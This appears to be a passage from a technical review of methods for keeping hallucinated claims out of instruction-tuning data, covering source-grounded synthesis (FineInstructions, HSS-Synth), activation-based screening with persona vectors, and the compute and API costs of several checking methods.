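Another approach keeps unsupported claims out from the start by giving the model that writes the answers a source document. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched them with web documents that could answer them. A small model fills in each template and writes the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a program fills in the middle. A judge model then removes poor pairs. This process produced about a billion examples.

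*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for the humanities and social sciences. A language model reads a web document and writes an instruction that the document could answer, and the teacher model then answers it with the document in view. When the teacher could see the document, the longest passage its answers shared with the document was twice as long on average, but the share of four-word sequences in common rose only from 25% to 27%. Peng and colleagues also report that a "copy ratio" (twice the length of the longest shared passage, divided by the length of the answer) rose from 0.42 to 0.78. These two values are hard to interpret because the average lengths they report imply a ratio below 0.1.

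Neither study measured hallucination. Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, and these scored 33.0% on a mixture of knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 24.0% for models trained on the original documents. Peng and colleagues found that showing the teacher the document raised the tuned model's average over 16 benchmarks from 55.2 to 57.8, but its score on MMLU, the benchmark closest to a test of factual knowledge, fell slightly.

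Both methods hide the document from the model during training. The document limits what the writer can invent, but a small model may still learn to state facts it cannot recall. This matters less in *FineInstructions* because it replaces pretraining, which aims to teach new facts. For a short tuning run, developers could keep the document in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did, or check the finished targets against what the base model knows.

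### Screening examples by the model's activations

Developers can also screen targets by their effect on a model's internal activations. In *Persona Vectors*, a study published by Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) prompted chat models to make things up and also prompted them not to. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as a direction for hallucination. To screen a training example, they measured how much further its target lay in this direction than the model's own response to the same prompt. Models trained on datasets with larger differences tended to hallucinate more. The method also caught examples that a judge model had missed, such as confident answers to vague requests.

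The score can rank whole examples without splitting them into claims. But it is an average over the response, so a single unknown number in a long, accurate answer would hardly change it. The direction also comes from models that were told to invent things, so it may not respond to a true statement that the model does not know, which is what UNIT and Recall Rewrite are meant to detect.

### Costs

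Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, plus the computation for about 400,000 answers from the base model. At the same rate, applying it to the 2.15 million prompts used to tune OLMo 3 would cost about $27,000. More than 60% of the fees went to writing the questions, which do not depend on the base model, so developers could reuse them for a second model and pay only about a third as much to check its answers and rewrite the targets.

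UNIT should need less compute because it uses the base model's probabilities without generating new answers. However, Wu and colleagues apply it only to questions that ask for information, since its uncertainty measure is unreliable for tasks such as mathematics and translation. *HSS-Synth* took 2,400 GPU hours to produce about 230,000 examples, or a little under 40 GPU-seconds each. Deleting a group of unfaithful examples takes the least compute. Thulke and colleagues only had to score the targets and retrain for about four hours on four GPUs, but they lost good examples along with bad ones.

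Checking targets against the base model cannot replace checking them against a document. If the user supplied the document from the tower example, Recall Rewrite would keep the outdated height because the model knows it, but a check against the document would remove it. If the document included the number of rivets, both checks would accept that number, because Becker and colleagues don't require a model to know what is in its prompt.
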